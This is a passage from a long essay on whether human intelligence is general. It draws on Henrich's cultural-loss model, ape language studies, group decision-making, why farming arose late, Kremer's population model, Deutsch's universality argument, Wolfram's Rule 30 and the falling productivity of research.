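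In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilful person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and do better. If α measures how much skill a typical learner loses and β measures how much learners vary, the average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having an unusually good model to copy, and it grows with the population because the best of many people is likely to be better than the best of a few. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

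$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

The threshold is about 616 people for a fairly simple skill with α/β = 7, and about 4,550 for a harder one with α/β = 9. A population of 4,000 could keep the first skill but would gradually lose the second, even with no change in anyone's brain.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected to both the model and the evidence. Henrich assumes that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person in the population, but in many societies people learn crafts mostly from their parents and close relatives. They argued that the benefit of a large population can disappear when people learn this way. The Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to give up some tools. For example, seals and shellfish may have offered more food for the effort than fish. Archaeologists also rarely know how many people lived in a prehistoric region, so they can't easily check the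 predicted link with population size.

Studies of recent societies disagree about how well population size predicts toolkits. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. Mark Collard and his colleagues have found that the riskiness of the environment predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population size does. Henrich and several colleagues replied to Vaesen that the number of people who exchange ideas matters more than a head count. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) reports some laboratory support for this, with partly connected groups and larger groups both accumulating improvements more readily.

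Tasmania is therefore a doubtful example of forgetting. But knowledge that exists only in people's heads does disappear when nobody learns it, so a species can become less capable without any individual becoming less intelligent.

### Children without culture and apes with it

Chollet claimed that children who grow up without human company develop no human intelligence and can no longer acquire language when they return to human society. The evidence for this is poor. Stories of children raised by wolves are mostly unreliable, and parents of neglected children often say they withdrew from the child because the child already seemed disabled. The best-documented case is Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her isolated until she was 13. She never fully acquired a language, but her father also abused her severely, which could have harmed her development in other ways.

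Even if growing up without human company does damage intelligence, Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't show that intelligence is stored in culture. An animal raised in darkness may never see properly, but the ability to see isn't stored in the light. Light was always present as brains evolved, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop without it, and the same goes for human company. The damage would show that brains need company to develop normally, but not how much information that company supplies.

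Deaf children in Nicaragua developed a language without inheriting one, though they needed each other to do it. In the late 1970s and 1980s, new schools in Managua brought together hundreds of them, most of whom knew only the gestures they used at home. Their teachers tried to teach them Spanish, without much success. The children developed their own sign language, and younger pupils made its grammar more regular and complex.

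Researchers have also tried the reverse experiment of giving human culture to apes. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua with their infant son, Donald. Gua did as well as Donald on many early tests, but she never said a word. Donald began to imitate her food calls, and the Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

Later apes did better. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to use symbols on a keyboard by watching researchers teach his mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues (1993) gave him 660 spoken requests, many too odd for him to have learned the response by routine. He carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. This counts against the idea that apes have no grasp of language at all. But Kanzi never came to talk fluently, as the girl did, though he lived with people and keyboards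 for decades.

The forum post's orangutans might still do better if they had language, because no experiment has fully taught it to an ape. But so far apes have learned only a little of the human culture people have offered them, so they lack some ability that human children bring to learning it.

Asking how much of human intelligence comes from brains and how much from culture may therefore be a mistake, like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width. It makes more sense to ask what explains the difference between two individuals. When a child and an ape grow up in the same house, their brains explain most of the difference in what they can later do. When we compare an engineer with a forager who lived 20,000 years ago, culture explains nearly all of the difference, because their brains were much the same. The argument from achievement usually relies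 on the first comparison, but the achievements it lists depend on the cultural differences in the second.

The collective account also has to explain where culture came from. Yudkowsky points out that humanity "didn't learn from aliens". Someone had to invent every technique that a culture passes on, even if they changed only one step of what they had learned. The Yandruwandha's ancestors worked out how to eat nardoo safely and Burke and Wills did not, though they all had the same kind of brain. The ancestors had much more time and could keep each other's discoveries.

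### Is a society an intelligent agent?

Yudkowsky doubts that the choice between individual and group matters much, because if a hundred agents pursue a goal coherently, an outsider might as well treat them as one agent. That is reasonable for predicting what humanity will do, but it doesn't help determine whether each human mind is general. It also assumes that the group acts coherently, which groups often don't.

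An agent takes in information and acts on it to reach its goals, whereas a store of knowledge, such as a library, only keeps it. Evans and colleagues cite a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding the economy they served, and they conclude that "the system was functionally more intelligent than he was". The accounts held more than he could remember, but the system was only a good record unless somebody used them to respond to a bad harvest. A state that raised taxes or released grain because of those records would be a better example of an agent, as would a company that changes its products when sales fall.

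Groups can have trouble forming consistent beliefs, even when every member is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss examples like this one. Three council members agree that they should build a flood wall only if the river is likely to flood and the wall would hold.

| | Is a flood likely? | Would the wall hold? | Should we build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
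| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for building the wall and then votes against it. List and Pettit conclude that a group needs some other procedure, such as voting on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. The council would then decide to build a wall that most of its members oppose. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some organised groups as agents in their own right, because the groups' views don't simply repeat those of their members. Companies, courts and states have such procedures, but humanity as a whole doesn't, so it is closer to a shared store of knowledge that many agents draw on.

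Groups can still do more than store their members' ideas. Moshman and Geil's students did far better at Wason's cards in groups than alone. If a group only had to contain one of the 9 per cent who could solve the task by themselves, the share of successful groups would be

$$1 - 0.91^5 \approx 38\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.91^6 \approx 43\%$$

for groups of five or six. The real figure was about 75 per cent, so some groups must have reached an answer that none of their members would have found alone. A majority vote without discussion would have solved the task less than 1 per cent of the time. The benefit came from people giving reasons and changing their minds, which each of them had to be able to do.

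A 1999 chess match shows that adding people to a group doesn't reliably make it more intelligent. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against thousands of people, who voted on each move with the help of four young experts, and he won. Yudkowsky takes this to show how inefficiently human brains combine when they can communicate only through speech and writing. The match was not a clean test, because Kasparov later admitted that he had read the other side's discussion forum. He had also learned from centuries of published games, so he was drawing on culture too.

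Institutions can also overlook information that their own members have. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates. When everyone had all the information, more than 80 per cent of groups picked the right one. When each member had only part of it, with the best candidate's strengths divided among the group, at most about a quarter did. Together the members still had all the information, but they mainly discussed what they all knew already.

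Organisations can fail to act on what their members know, even when lives are at stake. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. The seals failed and seven people died. Organisations can also miss a problem because it falls between two departments or because nobody's career depends on finding it. Unlike McGinn's closed truths, the missing idea is often already in someone's head, so an institution can sometimes fix the problem by changing who has to listen to whom.

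## Why did technology take so long to appear?

People living 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and they learned from one another as we do. But as far as archaeologists can tell, none of them farmed, smelted metal or wrote anything down. Almost all the human achievements people usually list come from the last few per cent of our species' history.

| Event | Years ago | Share of our species' history since then |
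|---|---|---|
| Our ancestors separate from those of chimpanzees | roughly 6 to 8 million | – |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens*, in Morocco | 300,000 | 100% |
| Shell beads, in Morocco | about 142,000 | 47% |
| Engraved pieces of ochre, in South Africa | 77,000 | 26% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 4% |
| Writing | 5,200 | 1.7% |
| Industry | 250 | 0.08% |

All these dates are approximate, and the shares depend on when you calculate them. If people are still farming 300,000 years from now, farming will account for 52 per cent of the species' history and will no longer look like a late development.

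### What do people infer from the dates?

Some people infer that humans are barely intelligent enough for what they have done, because a cleverer species would have started sooner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thought we filled that position because we got there first. One forum commenter called humans "so very marginally generally intelligent" that their general intelligence is hard to distinguish from noise, citing, among other evidence, isolated groups who were still using stone tools in the 1960s.

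Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, a blog post, gives an argument for Bostrom's conclusion.

1. Over about five million years, brains like a chimpanzee's gradually evolved into brains like ours.
2. Once a species is intelligent enough to start a civilisation, it soon does so. **(Disputed)**
3. Civilisation then changes so fast that brains have no time to improve much further.
4. Humans started a civilisation only about 12,000 years ago.
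5. Therefore humans have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to start one.

The disputed premise fits the dates poorly, because if the earliest *Homo sapiens* were already intelligent enough for civilisation, farming still took about 288,000 years to appear. The conclusion could still be roughly right, since 300,000 years is only 6 per cent of five million, and brains improving at a steady pace would not have changed much in that time. But a mind with the minimum intelligence for civilisation isn't necessarily narrow, just as a slow chip like the Intel 486 isn't a different kind of machine from a faster one.

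Other people are struck by how fast everything happened by evolutionary standards. According to Technically Exists, it took about 50 million years and major structural changes for brains to get from something like a rat's to something like a chimpanzee's. Getting from there to human brains took a tenth of the time and only minor changes. On this reading, a small improvement in brains had enormous effects.

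A third inference is that culture produced modern technology, on the assumption that brains hardly changed between the first beads and the first steam engines. A small but important change in brains could still have come first. Richerson and Boyd argue in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* that humans evolved the capacity for cumulative culture over several hundred thousand years, and that large, complex societies came later.

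### Was there a cognitive revolution?

The delay would be shorter if human minds became modern only recently. In one popular account, humans looked modern long before they thought like us. In a careful version of this account, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, fully modern behaviour appeared in Africa roughly 50,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein, who has long defended this view, suspects that a genetic change affecting the brain was responsible. If he is right, people with minds like ours took about 40,000 years to start farming, not nearly 300,000.

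McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the revolution is an illusion created by focusing too much on Europe. Modern humans reached Europe late and brought a full set of skills with them, so the skills seem to appear there suddenly. In Africa, they found many of the same skills tens of thousands of years earlier, including fine stone blades, bone tools, fishing, long-distance trade and the use of pigments. These skills appear at widely separated places and times, which suggests that people assembled them gradually, because a single genetic change should have produced them more or less together.

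Defenders of the revolution reply that a few early finds could be mistakes. According to the MIT handout, they want large numbers of patterned objects from deep, sealed layers before accepting a claim of early art. This is a reasonable standard for any single find, but discoveries such as the Moroccan beads have made the early record harder to dismiss.

More recent work has also moved away from the idea of steady progress. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence and found that innovations appeared, lasted and vanished at different times in different regions. They saw no sign that a single change in the brain caused this pattern. People with similar abilities apparently used them differently in different places and times.

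Missing artefacts are weak evidence of missing abilities. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes examined the belongings of three present-day African foraging groups, whose minds are as modern as anyone's, and concluded that they would leave very little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour, because wood, hide and body paint rot away. These groups come fairly close to making symbols only in perishable materials, though the archaeologist Steven Mithen thinks it unlikely that people in the past would have done so.

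American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* describes pigments, pierced beads and burials that archaeologists associate with Neanderthals. If Neanderthals also used symbols, symbols can't mark the moment when our species became uniquely intelligent.

Fossils and genes are more direct evidence about brains than artefacts are. Longrich points out in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* that artefacts tell us about culture, which may have changed long after brains did. The earliest *Homo sapiens* skulls held brains of modern size. Simon Neubauer and his colleagues (2018) found that brain shape changed more slowly and reached its present rounded form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows how the change in shape affected the way people thought.

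Geneticists estimate that the ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa began to separate from other humans more than 200,000 years ago. Khoe-San children learn languages, mathematics and everything else as other children do, so these shared abilities are probably at least that old. But the groups never stopped mixing completely, so a useful gene could have spread between them later.

### Have brains changed since farming began?

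The cultural explanation assumes that brains have stayed the same, which is probably not quite true. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) examined the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. The researchers looked for gene variants that kept becoming more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had almost certainly acted. Earlier studies of this kind had found at most 21.

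Akbari and colleagues also found that combinations of variants which now predict better performance on cognitive tests became more common over time. They warn that researchers measured these effects in industrialised societies, and that nobody knows what the variants did for early farmers. A variant that predicts test scores today might have spread because it affected something else, so the trend doesn't mean that ancient people were less intelligent.

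Another of their results makes strong selection on minds look less likely. They tested whether the places in the genome with the clearest signs of selection contribute more to different kinds of trait than comparable places chosen at random. A ratio of 1 means that both contribute equally.

| Kind of trait | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood, immunity and inflammation | 5.68 | 3.12–8.24 |
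| Behaviour | 1.23 | 0.99–1.46 |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 0.99 | 0.90–1.08 |

Selection evidently acted strongly on resistance to disease, perhaps because people had begun living in larger groups and closer to animals. Akbari and colleagues couldn't detect selection on behavioural and mental traits beyond what chance would produce. Many tiny shifts might still add up to a change in a predicted score, so the results don't contradict each other.

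The human brain has changed somewhat, but its recent changes are a poor explanation for why farming began when it did. Much of the selection came after farming began, and the study covers only one part of the world, whereas people in several others invented farming independently.

### Could anyone have farmed in the ice age?

The last ice age ended about 11,600 years ago, close to the time when farming began. This was also when the Pleistocene, the geological epoch that includes the ice ages, gave way to the Holocene, the warm period since. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) say they think the end of the ice age and the start of farming are connected. They argue that no one could have developed farming during the last ice age, however intelligent they were.

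The main reason Richerson and colleagues give is that the climate kept changing. Ice cores from Greenland record abrupt warmings and coolings, some lasting only a decade or two. Sea temperatures off California swung by about 8°C in the ice age but have varied by only about 2°C since. The researchers suggest that droughts and floods of a kind we now see once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers can respond to a bad year by eating something else, but farmers who depend on a few crops can't.

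Plants also grew less well. The air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 when the Holocene began, and much of the land was drier.

Farming also takes a long time to develop. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, people took about 4,000 years to go from simple foraging to settled farming villages. They had to find suitable plants, work out a balanced diet, and reorganise their year and their work. If they had started during the ice age, the climate would have changed several times before they finished.

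An older explanation is that people turned to farming only when slow population growth had filled up the world. Richerson and colleagues answer this with some arithmetic. If r is the yearly growth rate when food is plentiful, and z is the population as a fraction of the most the land can support, the time needed to grow from $z_0$ to z is

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{z(1-z_0)}{z_0(1-z)}$$

A population growing by at most 1 per cent a year can go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the number its land can feed in about 920 years. Starting from 10,000 people, it could fill the Old World in about 1,400 years. People must therefore have been short of food many times during the ice age without taking up farming.

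After the ice age, people invented farming independently about ten times, in places including the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. I think this is the best evidence that a lack of intelligence didn't cause the delay. The ancestors of the first Mexican farmers had left Asia thousands of years before anyone farmed there, and people reached New Guinea around 50,000 years ago. It would be a big coincidence if separate populations had all evolved the necessary intelligence within the same few thousand years. More likely, their common ancestors already had it, and people began farming because their circumstances changed.

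Highland New Guinea, which Richerson and colleagues listed as a doubtful case, has become a much stronger one since archaeologists excavated ancient fields there. Many highlanders still used stone axes in the twentieth century, but their ancestors had been farming since before farming reached Britain. This counts against treating stone tools as a sign of limited minds.

The climate explanation is harder to apply to the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide was higher than in the early Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years, but nobody seems to have farmed. Richerson and colleagues suggest that people were very likely not yet mentally capable of it, which relies on something close to the cognitive revolution that McBrearty and Brooks had disputed a year earlier. Richerson and colleagues also suggest that the climate was less stable than it looks.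 Some records support this, while others show about 10,000 steady years. If those years were steady and people already had minds like ours, the climate can't be the whole explanation. People may have lacked the tools and knowledge of plants that foragers built up later.

A cleverer species might also not have wanted to farm. Skeletons suggest that early farmers ate less well than foragers. Andrea Matranga's *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) argues that as the seasons became more extreme, people settled down to store food for the lean months, which protected them from starvation even if they ate less on average. Once settled, they could start planting. On this account, foragers who didn't farm were making a sensible choice for the conditions they lived in.

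### Do more people mean more inventions?

Climate might explain when farming started, but it doesn't explain why technology has kept speeding up since. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require human brains to have changed. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people end up using it, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large should improve its technology twice as fast. Better technology produces more food, which supports a larger population.

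Let A be the level of technology, p the population and g how inventive each person is. A dot means the rate of change. Kremer's two assumptions are

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = g\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here ȳ is the income at which a population neither grows nor shrinks, and α is a number below 1, because extra workers on the same land each add less food. Together, the two assumptions imply

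$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

so a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose that four million people take 10,000 years to become eight million. They then grow twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 5,000 years and the one after that 2,500. After ten doublings there are over four billion people. This takes just under 20,000 years, and the first doubling takes half of it. Someone looking back would see a long stretch in which nothing much happened and then a sudden burst, even though people were equally inventive throughout.

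Population estimates follow this pattern fairly well. World population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until AD 1, and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. For most of history, living standards also behaved as Kremer assumed. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, notes that they rose very little for thousands of years while technology and population grew, then rose sharply in less than two centuries. Taken literally, the model predicts an infinite population at some point, but Kremer adds that people have fewer children once they become rich.

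People have farmed for only 4 per cent of our species' history, but far more people were alive in that time than before. If you add up the population estimates in his table, about two thirds of all the years that people lived between 300,000 BC and 1990 came after 10,000 BC, and about a quarter after 1750. If inventions depend on how many people are around to make them, we should expect most of them to be recent.

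However, Kremer has no direct measure of early technology. He infers it from population, and the early population figures are little better than guesses. He admits that a different cause or a series of historical events might also explain the acceleration.

He therefore looked for a test that didn't depend on a single history. When the ice melted, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. These regions had started with similar technology, so those with more land, and hence more people, should have developed faster. The table compares estimates for around 1500 with Kremer's predictions, which he adjusted to match the Old World.

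| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer's ranking of the regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. Four regions can be ordered in 24 ways, so he put the chance of this match at 1 in 24 if population made no difference. Adding tiny Flinders Island, whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

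These odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. A larger region has more potential inventors, but it also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, and a comparison of four regions can't separate the two effects. The prediction for the Americas is also more than six times too low. Kremer points out that higher population estimates wouldn't change the order of the regions, but they would make this error worse. Many historians now put the population of the Americas at 50 million or more, which would make the prediction more than 20 times too low.

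The comparison still shows that a technological delay of thousands of years doesn't require a different kind of mind. By 1788, people in Britain had steam engines while people in Australia lived by foraging, though they belonged to the same species. The experiments on group size and the dispute over Tasmania leave it unclear how much of such a difference comes from population size alone.

### Is the record long enough to show success?

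Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, thinks it is too early to assume, as all these explanations do, that technology is a success. He proposes judging biological strategies by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, or 1,500 times as long as our species, without anything like general intelligence. The survivors of mass extinctions tended to have small bodies and flexible diets, and big brains don't seem to have helped.

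Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it, which he calls the existential risk paradox. By his count, humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He concludes that people should be cautious about building artificial general intelligence, even if it shares their values.

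Klotz's comparison isn't quite fair, because horseshoe crabs are a group in which many species have come and gone, whereas *Homo sapiens* is a single species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so ours is fairly young. His claim that self-made danger has no parallel is also doubtful. Cyanobacteria, which he praises for surviving for billions of years, filled the air with oxygen, and some geologists think this set off an ice age that nearly wiped them out.

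How long a species lasts doesn't measure how general its intelligence is. A microbe can last for billions of years by doing one thing in a place that never changes, but building a nuclear weapon takes knowledge of physics, chemistry and engineering that none of our ancestors needed. If people destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons, this would show that they had wide-ranging abilities but failed to control the results. Klotz has a stronger case against people who infer from our achievements that general intelligence is good for survival, because our species has existed for only 300,000 years, which is too short a time to tell.

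### What can the delay tell us about one mind?

Kremer's model makes it possible to state what Bostrom gets right. If a population starts with $p_0$ people, the time before it takes off is

$$T = \frac{1-\alpha}{g\,p_0}$$

Doubling either each person's inventiveness or the number of people halves the wait, so a cleverer species would have started sooner, other things being equal. We can't tell from the dates alone whether a population was large and dull or small and clever, and a harsh climate could have held back either. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, said human brain power was arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Kremer could agree if brain power includes the number of brains as well as their quality.

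The delay shows that a person with little to build on rarely invents anything important. By Kremer's population figures, people lived a combined total of roughly 590 billion years between 300,000 BC and 10,000 BC. Even if most of their inventions have rotted away, they produced very few major technologies for that many years of life. This counts against the idea that an intelligent person could work out most of science alone.

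People in the ice age may have been able to learn the things they failed to invent. Our species took about 295,000 years to invent writing. In the early nineteenth century Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read any language, saw white settlers using written messages and set out to create a writing system for Cherokee. He tried one symbol for each word, found that he needed far too many, and switched to symbols for syllables. After about 12 years he had a complete system of 86 characters, and within a few years thousands of Cherokee could read it. He had an advantage over everyone in the ice age because he had seen that writing was possible.

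## Can human understanding grow without limit?

When Sequoyah switched from symbols for words to symbols for syllables, he could write any Cherokee word, including words nobody had spoken yet. Deutsch (2011), in *The beginning of infinity*, calls this kind of change a jump to universality and argues that human minds made one too. He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained. If he is right, humans are generally intelligent however little they understand now, because no gap in their understanding has to be permanent.

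Numerals show how such a jump can happen. With tally marks, writing 1,000 takes 1,000 strokes. Roman numerals are shorter, but they need a new letter or convention whenever the numbers get much bigger. Ten digits whose values depend on their position can represent any whole number. The clerks and merchants who adopted this system wanted easier sums, so its universality was a by-product. Deutsch thinks something similar happened to our ancestors, who needed creativity to work out and copy one another's customs, and ended up able to explain things in general. A Fourmilab review of the book calls the emergence of the human brain a phase transition, a sudden change of state like water freezing.

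Deutsch also thinks that good explanations reach beyond the problem that prompted them. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld. You could swap in another goddess or bargain and the story would explain winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each half of the planet gets more direct sunlight for part of the year. You can't change the details of this explanation without spoiling it, but it also explains why Australia has summer in December and why Mars, which is tilted too, has seasons. In *David Deutsch’s worldview*, Gervet describes the practical side of this reach. Other organisms turn particular resources into more of their own kind, while people can turn anything into anything else that the laws of nature allow.

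Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and they can do this for any subject.
2. If people could never understand something explicable, they would lack either speed and memory or some special kind of thinking.
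3. Computers, like pencil and paper before them, can supply speed and memory. **(Disputed)**
4. No explicable thing requires a special kind of thinking that people lack. **(Disputed)**
5. Therefore people can explain anything that can be explained.

Deutsch supports the fourth premise by arguing that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than a realm of gods, so believing in it amounts to believing that the world isn't explicable. This doesn't follow, because a dog can't explain the tides, yet the tides aren't supernatural. Deutsch could answer that dogs don't explain anything, whereas people have already made the jump to explaining things and there is no further jump to make, but that assumes the point in dispute.

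The comparison with numerals also fails here. We can prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number, because we know exactly what a whole number is and have a rule for writing the next one. Nobody has defined "explanation" as exactly, and Deutsch admits that we understand little about how people create explanations.

### Running a program without understanding it

Deutsch's claim is different from the claim that brains are Turing-complete. He also believes that brains can run any program, given enough time and memory, but running a program doesn't require understanding it. A clerk could follow the instructions of a tax program for years without learning what a tax is. You can also understand a result without computing it. Odd numbers multiplied together always give an odd number, so you can understand why 7 multiplied by itself a million times is odd without working out the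 answer.

People with a full description of an alien physicist's brain could in principle simulate the alien's thoughts step by step on paper without understanding any of its answers. The universality of computation therefore supports only Deutsch's third premise. McGinn could accept it and still deny that people can form the concept that would explain consciousness.

A more practical version of the question, which avoids the word "understand", is whether a cleverer species could do anything useful that humanity never could. In the same way, chimpanzees could never build a radio telescope, however many generations they had, unless they evolved into something else. For a fair comparison, we should consider human civilisation as a whole and give it the lifetime of the universe. We should also rule out people building a machine as intelligent as they are to do the work, because its successes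 would then count as theirs.

Nobody has given an example that clearly meets these conditions. An unsolved problem may just need more time, and a provably impossible task, such as Hilbert's tenth problem, would be impossible for the cleverer species too.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram comes close to an example of something humanity could never do. People can fly helicopters, he writes, but they never managed to control four-rotor quadcopters until digital flight controllers could handle most of the control. Extra centuries of thought wouldn't have helped, because a pilot has no time to think once a quadcopter is falling. Yet people did solve the problem by building the controller. Whether there is anything humanity could never do therefore depends on how much of the work we let tools take over, and there is no obvious line between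 a tool and a substitute for human ability.

### When does a difference of degree become a difference in kind?

Critics of Deutsch object that people can't be universal in the strict sense because their memories and lives are finite. His defenders answer that people can add memory whenever they need it, by buying another notebook or building another computer.

This reply is good but limited. Nobody will ever write out a number with $10^{90}$ digits, because the observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms for the ink, but we still say our numerals can express any whole number, meaning that the system itself sets no maximum. Deutsch can say the same about explanation, as long as he claims only that people could always understand more than they do now, not that they could one day understand everything.

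Some explanations might still be too large for anyone to hold in mind, even with a notebook to store the parts. One person whose working memory was damaged by a stroke described losing track of any problem with a second level of indirection, such as a note giving the location of another note. The stroke had only reduced how much they could hold in mind, but the change felt sudden and total. About two weeks into recovery, they reinvented the idea of making a list and immediately felt much cleverer.

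It's only an anecdote, but it illustrates both sides of the dispute. A smaller memory put a whole class of problems out of reach, so a larger one might open up problems that nobody can follow now. But a list restored much of the ability lost to the stroke. Deutsch's view requires such aids to work every time, so it would fail if even one important explanation couldn't be broken into pieces small enough for a person to understand.

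### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

Wolfram thinks that parts of the world resist explanation by any mind. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Write 1 for a black cell and 0 for a white one. To get a cell in the next row, look at the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

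- the left neighbour is black
- the cell above or its right neighbour, or both, are black.

Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are

```
        1
       111
      11001
     1101111
    110010001
```

Starting from the top row, numbered 0, the middle cells read 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and they continue without any pattern that anyone has found. To reach the middle cell of row 1,000,000 by working row by row, you would have to work out about 500 billion cells, which would take nearly 16,000 years at one a second. Nobody has proved that there's no quicker way, so Rule 30 is a likely but unproven example of irreducibility.

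The left edge is different. From row 2 onwards, every row begins 1, 1, 0, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. This must continue, because the rule always makes the fourth cell the opposite of the fourth cell in the row above. You can therefore know that the fourth cell of row 1,000,000 is 0 without working out the rows between. Wolfram calls such a shortcut a pocket of reducibility. He thinks that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them, that brains survive by using them, and that science progresses by finding more.

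This supports Deutsch's claim that human understanding can grow without limit, but his conclusion depends on a separate claim, that people can understand anything that can be understood. If there are infinitely many shortcuts, people need never run out of things to discover. But the same could be true of a mind that found only a narrow selection of them, just as there are infinitely many even numbers although they leave out all the odd ones.

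Wolfram suspects that bigger brains could hold more of these shortcuts in mind and reach further into abstraction. He compares people listening to such a mind to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he also reports that most higher abstractions don't feel different in kind once he understands them, and that ideas which once baffled users of his programming language now only have to be taught. He expects some things to be beyond brains of any size, such as combinators, which express all of computation with a few abstract operations and no familiar concepts. All this is informed guesswork, based partly on how artificial neural networks have gained abilities as they grew. Irreducibility also limits minds in general, since a larger brain would still have to work through Rule 30's middle column row by row if no shortcut exists.

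### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep knowledge growing. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from the equation

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in computer chips using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. By 2014, the companies needed about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to achieve the same growth. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, had therefore fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about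 every ten years. Across the American economy, it has fallen by roughly 5 per cent a year since the 1930s.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) proposed one reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man*. Newcomers to a field have to learn what earlier researchers found before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. He predicted that inventors would start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, and he found all three trends in American patent records. Each decade, inventors' age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years and team size grew by about 17 per cent.

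If the starting age kept rising at that rate, an inventor who would start at 30 today would start at 90 in a thousand years. Growth could continue only if people lived longer, specialised further or found simpler ways to express what they knew. Deutsch expects simplification to help. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he argued that deeper theories replace many shallow ones, so that one person may eventually be able to understand everything that is understood. Positional numerals simplified arithmetic so much that children now do divisions that were hard for experts using Roman numerals. The patent records suggest that such simplifications haven't helped inventors enough to stop the starting age from rising.

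Specialisation also makes it harder to notice connections between fields. Wolfram describes "grand analogies", such as applying an idea from relativity to evolution. Somebody has to know both subjects to notice one, and Wolfram thinks larger minds could find connections that we can't.

None of this evidence shows that growth will stop. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that the number of researchers stays fixed while their productivity falls in proportion to the cube of A:

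$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{c}{A^3} \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^3 = A_0^3 + 3ct$$

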